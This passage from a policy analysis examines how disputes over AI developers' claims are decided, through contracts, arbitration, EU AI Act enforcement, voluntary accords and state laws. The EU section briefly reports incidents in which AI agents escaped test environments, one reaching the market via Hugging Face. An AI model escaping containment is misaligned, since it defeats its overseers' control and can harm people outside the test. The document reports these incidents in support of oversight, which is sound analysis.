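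The companies called the panel independent and expert but published almost nothing about how it would work. The announcement did not define AGI, name a test for it, or state how many members the panel would have and who would choose them. It also did not explain which company had to prove its case, how long the panel had to decide, or whether the loser could appeal. The full contract is confidential and may have covered some of this. Simon Willison, a software developer who traced the history of the clause, quotes an earlier report that the companies had tied AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. A panel of accountants could check that much more easily than a panel of computer scientists could recognise general intelligence, although the companies could still dispute what "capable of earning" meant.

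The agreement also subjected Microsoft's models to compute thresholds if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI. Microsoft described the thresholds as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but gave no figure or counting rule. The two companies could have disagreed about how to count recomputation and discarded data, just as a developer and a regulator could.

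In February 2026, the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. They amended the agreement again in April. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI would keep paying 20 per cent of revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which the article describes as an apparent reference to the AGI clause. The panel therefore seems to have lost its main purpose, but the companies did not say they had abolished it.

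If the panel had still mattered in September 2026, it might have had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. It would have had no published rule for settling the argument over which of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores to use. The companies avoided this kind of dispute by making their contract depend on a date and a sum of money instead of a judgment about intelligence, and other parties to AI contracts could do the same.

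### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has the most developed powers to decide disputes over the models covered by its compute rules. It acts through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The AI Act sets out a sequence of steps that can run from a warning to a fine, but the Commission doesn't have to follow every step.

A case may start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 experts. Under Article 68, the Commission selects them, and they must be independent of AI developers and publish their interests. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of members to support an alert, which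 is 31 if the panel is full. An alert must give facts and reasons, but it does not oblige the Commission to act.

The Commission can then demand documents and other information under Article 91. It must explain why it wants them, set a deadline and state the possible fines. The panel can also ask the Commission to send such a request. The Commission would probably use one to get the scheduler logs for the model in the refund dispute.

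If the answers don't show whether the developer has complied, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company doesn't learn what the evaluators tried. OpenAI's critics wanted Apollo to have this kind of access, which the Commission can demand without negotiating a contract.

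The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. The Commission must consider the experts' contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, so it would have to weigh METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI before appointing METR. This rule is sensible, but the people with the most experience testing these models tend to have worked with the developers.

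These powers would be less useful for finding hidden chips, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention a power to search a developer's premises. If a developer left 5,000 chips off its list, the Commission would have to learn about them from someone else, such as a whistleblower or a supplier.

But the Commission could avoid the argument over the total. Article 52 allows it to designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria, including the model's size, abilities and number of users. The developer would then have the same duties as the developer of a model above the threshold, whether it had used 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 1.15 × 10²⁵. It could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons. The Commission would still need to establish the total to punish the developer for not reporting that the model had passed the threshold.

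Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation raises serious concern about it. Where necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

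The last step is a fine, which Article 101 caps at 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, supplying misleading information, denying access to a model or ignoring a requested measure, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that reported 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith, using a method accurate to within the permitted 30 per cent, would have a reasonable defence even if the true total was over the threshold.

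Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer sees the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets redacted. Normally, outside lawyers, economists and technical experts chosen by the developer can read the whole file, but they cannot show the restricted parts to its staff. If the evidence included a cloud provider's confidential records, the engineers who ran the training might never see them, leaving outside experts to spot any mistakes.

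The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A developer that wants to defend its compute figure should therefore keep its logs for much longer than 90 days.

The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. They have less freedom with other decisions, such as a designation. In technical cases, they have usually checked whether the Commission's evidence was accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion, without substituting their own assessment. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

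### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission said it would begin with compliance dialogues and use formal powers where those were not enough. It sent its first information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

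One group of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request under Article 91, although the title makes a reply sound optional.

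On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. The scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss incidents of this kind, and again on 23 November.

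On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the Commission could open investigations next.

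The companies may dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That is a reasonable reading of the law's purpose, but a court may decide that the text does not support it.

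The Commission has also hired a consortium, including two consultancies and France's national testing laboratory, to carry out technical assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a qualified alert, a formal evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine against a developer of a general-purpose model. It is therefore using its power to get answers from developers, but its power to settle disagreements about those answers is still untested.

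### Deciding while scientists disagree

Some people object that judges should not rule on questions that divide scientists. If METR and Anthropic cannot agree on whether Anthropic's models have crossed a threshold for automated research, a judge trained in law is unlikely to know which of them is right, and may favor the expert who explains things more clearly.

Part of the answer is that many disputes only look scientific. In the refund case, the experts agree on how training works and disagree about one share, which a test can measure. Whether work lost in a crash counts is a question of interpreting a rule, which judges do every day.

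When the evidence leaves doubt, a judge can still decide the case by asking whether the side with the burden of proof has proved enough. Suppose a court-appointed expert estimates the training total at 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 10 per cent either way. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 77 per cent chance that the true total is over 10²⁵. In an ordinary civil case, the customer has to show that the total is more likely than not to be over 10²⁵, so it wins. The Commission might fail to justify a fine on the same evidence, because in competition cases the EU courts give companies the benefit of the doubt.

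The civil standard of proof can also be lower than a scientist would expect. Suppose a developer claims that its coding model repairs at least 80 per cent of faults, and the model repairs 74 out of 100 in a test. If the contract rejects the claim only when the whole 95 per cent interval lies below 80 per cent, this result is not enough to reject it. But if the contract has no such rule, and the judge starts with no view about the model's success rate, the result implies a roughly 94 per cent chance that the true rate is below 80 per cent. The customer would probably win, unless the judge thought the shortfall too small to matter. Parties that want a scientific standard of proof should write it into the contract.

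Courts sometimes decide a case without settling the scientific question. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled on Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic, which Japan defended as research. The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to settle how scientists should study whales. They found the design unreasonable, partly because Japan had given little attention to methods that did not kill whales. Similarly, if a developer claimed that its model cannot help make a nerve agent, a court could ask whether the developer had tested the model as thoroughly as the danger required.

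This is a good reply for disputes about money. If a judge wrongly refuses the refund, the customer loses $20 million, and the parties knew that risk when they signed. The reply is less convincing for questions of safety, where a finding that nobody has proved a model dangerous could reassure people who should still be worried. Who bears the burden of proof then matters as much as the evidence. The AI Act puts that burden on a developer that seeks an exemption for a model above the compute threshold. That seems right, because the developer has the model, the records and the money for testing.

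## Choosing between a report and a ruling, or using both

The customer who wants its $20 million back needs a ruling, while a customer still deciding whether to buy needs a report before signing. In other cases, the choice is less clear and involves trade-offs.

| | Report | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often weeks, if the developer cooperates | Months, or about two years for a full arbitration |
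| Access to evidence | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Orders to produce records, with adverse inferences if they are missing |
| Cost of error | Mostly reputation, and the reviewer can publish a correction | Money or lost business, with few ways to reopen the facts |
| Secrecy | Public, with redactions | Usually private in arbitration, mostly public in court |
| Legitimacy | Comes from the reviewer's expertise and independence | Comes from consent or law, and from a fair hearing |
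| Willingness to disclose | Probably higher | Probably lower for a developer that expects to lose |

Arbitrators can see more evidence than most reviewers but may share their conclusions with only the two parties. If 50 customers bought the same model, one could win a refund in arbitration without the other 49 learning that the developer's figure was wrong.

### Do stronger consequences produce worse evidence?

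The main argument for keeping reports separate from rulings has three premises:

1. A finding is more valuable if it has stronger consequences.
2. Stronger consequences give the developer more reason to withhold evidence and contest the finding.
3. Whoever makes the finding depends on the developer for evidence.

If all three hold, a penalty meant to deter false claims could leave everyone knowing less about which claims are false.

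Attaching a consequence such as a refund to a finding makes it more valuable only if the finding is right and somebody can carry out the consequence. A correct finding that triggers a $20 million refund is worth more to the customer than one that only embarrasses the developer, but if the finding is wrong, the refund takes $20 million from a company that kept its promise.

There is little direct evidence on how AI developers would respond to larger penalties, but a simple calculation supports the premise about withholding. Suppose the logs would prove that the developer owes the $20 million refund, and that without them the customer has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Withholding the logs reduces the developer's expected payment to $12 million, saving it $8 million. If the only consequence were instead a bad report that would cost $2 million in lost sales, withholding would save $0.8 million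 at the same odds. If refusing to cooperate costs $1 million in bad publicity, the developer would show its logs to the reviewer but not to the arbitrator.

A developer whose logs would prove it right has the opposite incentive, since it has more to gain from producing them when more money is at stake. But it may still hesitate, because if a check wrongly flags 5 per cent of true claims, a $20 million refund clause costs an honest developer $1 million on average, not counting the risk to its trade secrets.

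The parties can change these incentives by making it expensive to withhold evidence. In the example, the contract could require the developer to pay about $13.3 million extra if it fails to produce its logs and then loses. Withholding the logs would then be as costly as disclosing them. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce contractual penalties they consider excessive, so the parties would need to justify the amount.

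How much outsiders depend on the developer for evidence is the premise that varies most from case to case. Outsiders can test a released model or check a cloud provider's bills, but the developer holds the best evidence about an unreleased model or a training run in its own data centre. The argument for starting with a report is therefore strongest for claims about such models and runs, and much weaker when the public can test the claim or an authority can compel disclosure of the evidence.

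### How often a flag is right

Strong consequences also require more accuracy than a single check may provide. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 claims, and 50 are false. The check catches 95 per cent of the false claims but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true ones. It would then flag about 48 false claims and about 48 true ones, so half of the flagged claims would be true.

| | False claims | True claims | Share of flags that are right |
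|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 50 | 950 | – |
| First check flags | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50 per cent |
| Second check also flags | 45.1 | 2.4 | 95 per cent |

A flag from this apparently accurate check is right only half the time, because true claims far outnumber false ones. A second, independent check of the flagged claims removes nearly all the mistaken flags, but raises the share of false claims missed from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

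How often a flag is right depends heavily on what share of developers' claims are false, which nobody knows. If the share is 1 per cent, one flag is right about 16 per cent of the time and two flags about 78 per cent. If reviewers check only claims that have drawn a serious complaint, and 30 per cent of those are false, one flag is right about 89 per cent of the time. A first check is therefore more useful when it follows a complaint backed by evidence than when it is done at random.

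One flag justifies asking for more records, ordering the developer to keep its logs and paying for another check, but it should not lead directly to a sanction. In the example, a customer with one flag would have exactly a 50 per cent chance of being right, just short of the civil standard of proof. Two flags would be enough for a refund. They would still be wrong about one time in 20, so an authority considering a large fine should also examine the developer's explanation.

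All this assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If half of the mistaken flags come from an error that both checks share, two flags are right only about 64 per cent of the time. If all of them come from shared errors, the second check adds almost nothing. For example, two engineers who both count recomputation when the contract excludes it will agree and both be wrong. Shared errors can also hide false claims. Two reviewers who work from the same list of 50,000 chips will both miss the 5,000 chips that aren't on it.

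A second check should therefore use different people, records and methods where possible. If the first reviewer used the developer's logs to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, the second could start with the cloud provider's bills or re-run segments of the training. Hiring another firm to repeat the same calculation would catch arithmetic mistakes but not a false log.

### Waiting for a ruling while the models change

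Doing two checks takes time, and getting a ruling takes longer. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) administers hundreds of new arbitrations a year, and its cases that ended in a final award took a median of 23 months and an average of 27, according to Mondaq. Meanwhile, the leading AI model changes every few weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many measures of performance, has changed 17 times since February 2024. The median model held the top position for about seven weeks.

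| Process | Time | Number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| ICC emergency order | 15 days | 0.3 |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face report, from agreement to publication | 4 weeks | 0.6 |
| ICC highly expedited arbitration | 3 months from the first case conference | 1.9 |
| ICC expedited arbitration | 6 months | 3.7 |
| ICC arbitration to final award | 23 months (median) | 14 |

These are targets for the three fast ICC procedures, and arbitrators sometimes miss them. According to DWF's *What the 2025 ICC statistics really tell us*, 65 per cent of expedited awards arrived on or around the six-month schedule.

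A slow ruling can still be useful. The refund is still worth $20 million after 23 months, and the compute used in a past training run doesn't change. A published ruling could also guide later contracts. But 23 months is far too long for a customer choosing between two models, or for a company losing sales to a rival's false claim about its newest model. A report within a month would help them more, even if it were less certain.

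The ICC's expedited arbitration may also be less suitable for cases with extensive evidence or complex issues, according to Mondaq's *The Revised 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules*. HSF Kramer's *A faster path to resolution* (2026) explains that the ICC introduced it to reduce the time and cost of producing documents, presenting expert evidence and holding hearings. A dispute over compute may depend on those steps. Expedited arbitration applies automatically only to disputes worth up to $4 million under new contracts, so the parties to the $20 million contract would have to opt in. They would also have to opt in to the three-month procedure, which Akin's *International Arbitration* describes as designed for simpler disputes or separate issues.

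An interim order can limit the damage while the parties wait. It might require the developer to keep its logs and a copy of the disputed model, or to place the $20 million with a neutral third party. Under the ICC's rules, an emergency arbitrator can issue such an order before the main tribunal exists, but emergency arbitrators often refuse. ICC (2026) reports 25 decisions in 2025, of which 15 dismissed the request, six granted it in full and four granted part of it.

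Sometimes asking for an order could cause the harm it is meant to prevent, for example if a developer responded by deleting its logs. The ICC's 2026 rules let an emergency arbitrator issue an order without telling the other side first. The arbitrator must then hear that side immediately, and can change or cancel the order.

A single flag may be wrong half the time, so an interim order should cost the developer little if the developer turns out to be right. Keeping logs for another year is cheap. Withdrawing a model for three months could cost the developer far more than the refund, so a tribunal should demand stronger evidence before ordering it, or require the customer to deposit money to compensate the developer if the claim fails. Safety cases are harder because leaving a dangerous model available for three months could do irreversible harm.

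### The Indus Waters dispute

A dispute between India and Pakistan shows what can happen when an expert and a tribunal work on the same questions at once. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 lets India build hydroelectric plants on three rivers that flow into Pakistan, but limits the plants' design. If a joint commission can't resolve a disagreement, an engineer acting as neutral expert can decide technical questions listed in the treaty. A court of arbitration, made up of lawyers and engineers, can decide any dispute over what the treaty means or how it applies. Both make binding decisions, so the neutral expert resembles an expert under a contract more than a reviewer who only reports.

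Each route had worked once before. A neutral expert settled a disagreement over one dam in 2007, and a court of arbitration ruled on the Kishenganga plant in 2013 (Sanan, 2025, *The Indus Waters Treaty*).

The trouble began when Pakistan raised further objections to Kishenganga and to Ratle, a larger plant that India planned to build. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court*, Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in 2015, withdrew the request after India repeatedly rejected it, and requested a court of arbitration in August 2016. India then asked for a neutral expert on nearly the same questions. The World Bank, which helps make the appointments, paused both processes from December 2016 until 2022.

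Both cases then went ahead. In 2023 the court ruled that India's later request for an expert could not stop it from hearing a case Pakistan had already begun. In January 2025 the neutral expert ruled that he could also proceed, because nothing in the treaty prevented parallel cases. Sanan warned that the court and the expert could reach inconsistent decisions.

India never accepted the court and took no part in its hearings, but it cooperated with the neutral expert, whom it had requested. Only the expert had been able to visit the disputed plants. Since both could bind India, the difference probably had more to do with which body India considered legitimate, so the case is weak evidence that parties disclose more to an expert than to a tribunal.

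Even that cooperation ended after a militant attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025. India announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance" and asked the neutral expert to suspend his work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026) reports that he refused, because agreeing would have let one side decide when the case stopped and resumed. India withdrew, and in November he held a meeting in Vienna without it.

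Meanwhile, India was building the Ratle dam, and Pakistan asked the neutral expert to get India to promise to delay some of the concrete work. He found he had no power to require such a promise, but warned that India might later have to alter finished parts. Pakistan took a similar request to the court on 4 March 2026. On 31 August the court barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels until 90 days after the expert's final decision, which Arab News reports is expected in July 2027. The court also ordered India to report changes to its building schedule, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), but refused two of Pakistan's other requests.

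The court took almost six months to issue this urgent order, and India rejected it the same day. The Tribune's *‘Illegal body’: India rejects Hague court’s Indus Waters Treaty ruling* reports that India calls the court illegally constituted and says its decisions will not affect work on the plants. If the expert keeps to his schedule, he will decide on the designs almost 11 years after Pakistan first requested the court.

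### Rules for a two-stage system

A contract that uses both an expert and an arbitrator should fix their order, so that it doesn't matter who files first. The expert would measure, and the arbitrator would take the case only after the expert reported or missed a deadline. If the parties could not agree on an appointment, an outside body would make it within days, with no power to pause the process. Somebody must also be available from the start to issue interim orders, because an expert may lack the power to protect what they are investigating, as happened at Ratle.

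The contract should also state when the engineer and the arbitrator must defer to each other. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025) explains how the court resolved this question under the Indus treaty. A court's awards control what later neutral experts may decide, while an expert's decision on a particular plant binds a court if the decision is within the expert's authority. In a compute dispute, the arbitrator would similarly accept the engineer's measurements, and the engineer would accept the arbitrator's interpretation of the contract. If the contract's meaning were still in dispute, the engineer would calculate a total for each interpretation.

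Requiring the arbitrator to accept the engineer's measurement saves time, but it means the arbitrator can't act as a second check on it. If the contract imposes a penalty as well as a refund, it should require a second engineer to confirm the measurement by another method.

One party's absence should not stop the case or decide it automatically. The Indus court treated India as bound, but it did not accept Pakistan's claims without checking them. It kept India informed, looked for India's views in old correspondence, questioned Pakistan and ordered it to produce historical records. The neutral expert also told India that it could return at any time. An absent developer should also be able to return at any time, but not to make the others repeat completed steps.

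The parties should also agree on which evidence passes from the expert to the arbitrator. Pakistan had to apply for permission to submit documents from the expert's proceedings to the court, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* (2026) records. A contract could let logs and measurements pass automatically but keep interviews with employees confidential unless other records confirm what the employees said. Employees might then speak more freely to the expert, although the arbitrator would lose some useful evidence.

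### The disputed training run in two stages

If the refund contract follows these rules, opts in to the ICC's three-month procedure and requires the developer to prove any deduction from the total shown by the records, the case could run as follows in 2027.

| Date | Step | Possible exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The customer complains, citing the reviewer's estimate of 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must stop deleting records. | The developer refunds the fee |
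| 8 March | The parties choose an engineer, or a professional body appoints one | The parties settle |
| 22 March | Deadline for the developer's logs, invoices and training code | None, because the engineer continues without any missing records |
| 19 April | The engineer sends both sides a draft and invites corrections | The parties settle |
| 3 May | The engineer issues final figures | If every reading gives the same result, the developer pays within 14 days or the customer drops the claim |
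| 17 May | Deadline to request arbitration on any remaining question | The claim ends if the customer makes no request |
| 31 May | The arbitrator holds the first case conference | The parties settle |
| 31 August | Deadline for the award | The arbitrator orders the refund or rejects the claim |

If the customer learns that the developer deletes its logs after 90 days and doubts that the developer will stop, the customer can ask for an emergency order on 1 March and should have a decision by 16 March.

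The engineer re-runs segments from across the training run and finds that the chips repeated 40 per cent of the forward pass. Excluding this recomputation reduces the total from 1.15 × 10²⁵ to 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Excluding the 0.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work lost in crashes as well reduces it to 0.98 × 10²⁵. The engineer estimates a margin of error of 1 per cent, so the result depends on whether the contract counts the lost work.

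The engineer also measures utilisation during the re-runs and compares it with the site's power records. The original reviewer took the 40 per cent figure from the developer's monitoring software, so reusing it could repeat the same mistake.

The dispute is now simple enough for a fast arbitration, because the arbitrator only has to interpret the contract and doesn't need to hear from the engineers who ran the data centre. The developer refunds $20 million if lost work counts and otherwise keeps the fee. The measurements are available after nine weeks and the award after six months at most, compared with a median of 23 months for an ordinary ICC case.

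If the developer had refused to hand over its logs and code, it could not have proved any recomputation. The engineer would have left the total at 1.15 × 10²⁵, and the developer would probably have lost. Because it handed them over, it has a reasonable chance of keeping the fee.

If the contract also had a penalty for deliberate misstatement, the arbitrator should probably not impose it. Excluding the lost work, the engineer's total is only about 2 per cent above the 9.6 × 10²⁴ that the developer declared, so the declaration looks more like an honest reading of an unclear rule than a lie.

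## How a private developer comes to be bound

The engineer and the arbitrator in the refund dispute have power over the developer only because it signed a contract giving them that power. Most people who rely on a developer's claims have no such contract. If a developer says that an outside auditor will examine its safety controls by a certain date, and that date passes without an audit, what anyone can do about it depends on where the obligation comes from.

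| Source | What the developer agreed to | Can it withdraw? | If it hires no auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Whatever it announced | At any time | Bad publicity |
| Contract | The terms it signed | Only as the contract allows | Another party can seek money or an order |
| Condition of a licence or purchase | Terms attached to something it wants | Yes, by giving that thing up | It loses the licence or the sale |
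| Statute | Nothing, since the law applies anyway | Only by moving outside the law's reach | A public authority can seek a penalty |
| Treaty carried out through national law | Nothing, since governments made the agreement | No, but its government may | Its own government enforces the national law |

The order is roughly from weakest to strongest. The treaty comes last because it can oblige a government to pass a statute and keep it in force, although it usually binds the developer less directly than the statute does.

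### The White House accord

In the accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI publicly promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Mascellino notes that the document is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements.

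President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that the companies are committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

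On 3 December, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, they will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards in place. Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

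The dates make the pledge easier to check, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, but they don't make the audit any better. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring a firm that spends a week reading a few documents.

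A company that missed both dates, or left the accord, would break no law. It might lose favour with a government that buys AI systems and controls chip exports, and that risk could be a strong incentive to comply. But the risk would depend on the president's attitude at the time, and outsiders could not demand that the government respond.

Earlier pledges show how quickly such commitments can become uncertain. In 2023, several AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would, among other things, test their models internally and externally. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. After the 2024 election, journalists asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Only some said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's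 voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not mean they broke their promises. FedScoop also found evidence of progress, such as Salesforce's report that it had improved its testing, though it was not clear that the companies had done this work because of the pledge.

Outsiders cannot check a pledge whose terms are secret. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In August, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review such models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). If a company refused a review, the public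 might not know that it had promised to accept one.

A pledge can still create some legal risk. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as consumer deception, and it could apply the same reasoning to a company that falsely announced that an auditor had approved its model. It would have a weaker case against a company that openly dropped its promise before customers relied on it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

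Clothing brands faced a similar choice between a pledge and a contract after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

The brands signed a five-year agreement to have independent inspectors examine their suppliers' factories and publish the results. They also had to make suppliers carry out repairs, stop doing business with those that refused, and negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. If a union thought a brand had broken its promises, the case went first to a committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take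 the case to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

The unions used this procedure twice in 2016, accusing two brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to help make the repairs affordable. The brands objected that the committee had never properly decided the complaints, but in 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the cases could go ahead. Both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund to support workers. The arbitrators kept the brands' names secret but allowed the public to know that the cases existed.

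Both cases settled, so the arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken its promises, and no court had to enforce an award. But the unions obtained money for repairs from a company that had not at first accepted their complaint. If the company had only made a pledge, it could have refused to discuss the complaint further. Some large American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign and set up their own safety programme, which gave unions no comparable right to take them to arbitration.

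The White House accord covers most of the same subjects (inspections, repairs and reports) but gives no outside party a right to complain. The six companies could turn it into a contract by signing the same promises with, say, an association of their largest customers. The contract would state what the auditor may see, how long the promises last and where arbitration takes place. A company that hired no auditor by 31 December could then be ordered to appoint one, or someone else could appoint one for it under a set procedure.

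AI developers have less reason to sign than the brands had. The brands were under pressure after more than a thousand deaths, and unions already represented many of the people at risk. No organisation has a similar claim to represent everyone an AI model might harm. A developer would also accept checks on its own secrets, while the brands mainly accepted checks on their suppliers.

### Conditions and forced consent

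A condition ties the promise to something the developer wants. A government department might buy a model only if an outside auditor has confirmed the developer's compute figure, or a cloud provider might require customers that rent more than 10,000 chips to accept arbitration of compute disputes. The developer can refuse and go elsewhere, but if it has no alternative, it may argue that it never really consented.

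Professional athletes have tested this argument for years. To enter international competitions, they usually have to agree that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), in Switzerland, will decide their disputes with the federations that run their sports. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, signed such an agreement before the 2009 world championships. The International Skating Union then banned her for two years because of unusual blood values. She denied doping, but CAS refused her request for a public hearing and upheld the ban.

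Three courts considered whether her consent was good enough:

- In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the arbitration agreement. It accepted that the Skating Union had a monopoly, but found that CAS was a genuine arbitral tribunal and that the union had not abused its power by requiring her to use it.
- In 2018, the European Court of Human Rights found that the arbitration was compulsory, because her only alternative was to give up her profession. CAS therefore had to offer the guarantees of a fair trial. A majority found it independent enough, but the court ruled that it should have given her a public hearing.
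- In 2022, Germany's Constitutional Court overturned the 2016 judgment, because the German court had not given enough weight to the lack of a right to a public hearing, and sent the case back to Munich.

In August 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related question in a case brought by RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club. FIFA, which governs world football, had punished the club for selling investors a share in the value of its players' future transfers. CAS upheld the punishment, and a Swiss court rejected the club's challenge. Belgian courts then treated the matter as closed, even though the club argued that FIFA's rules broke EU law.

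The Court of Justice held that a national court cannot treat an arbitration award as conclusive before checking it, if a sports federation imposed the arbitration on clubs or players and the dispute concerns their economic activity in the EU. The national court must be able to examine whether the award respects fundamental EU rules, including those on competition and free movement. It can review how the arbitrators interpreted the law and applied it to the facts. It must also be able to stop a breach and order compensation.

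These courts allowed compulsory arbitration on the condition that the tribunal is independent, the procedure is fair and an ordinary court can review the most important issues. Suppose European governments let companies sell advanced models only if they accept a specialist tribunal for disputes over compute. Under Pechstein, the tribunal would probably need to hold a public hearing if a developer asked for one, with closed sessions for trade secrets. Under Seraing, a developer might persuade a national court to check whether an award complies with EU competition law, although that judgment concerned a sports federation and other courts would have to decide how far it extends.

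The $20 million refund contract is different, because two companies negotiated it and either could have refused to sign. A large AI developer, which has lawyers and other customers, would also find it harder to show that it had no choice than a skater like Pechstein, who had only one federation.

American law has accepted compulsory arbitration as part of a licensing scheme. A company that registers a pesticide must submit safety data, and later applicants can rely on some of that data if they offer to pay for it. If the companies cannot agree on the price, an arbitrator sets it, and courts can review the award only for fraud or other misconduct. In Thomas v. Union Carbide (1985), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that only a federal court could decide these disputes. The ruling depended on the close link between the payments and a public licensing programme, so a law that sent all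 disputes about AI to arbitration would be harder to defend.

### What state laws compel

A statute can bind a developer without its consent. Three American states have passed broadly similar laws for developers of the most advanced models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that started in California and that New York and Illinois follow closely.

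| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it, from 2028 |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
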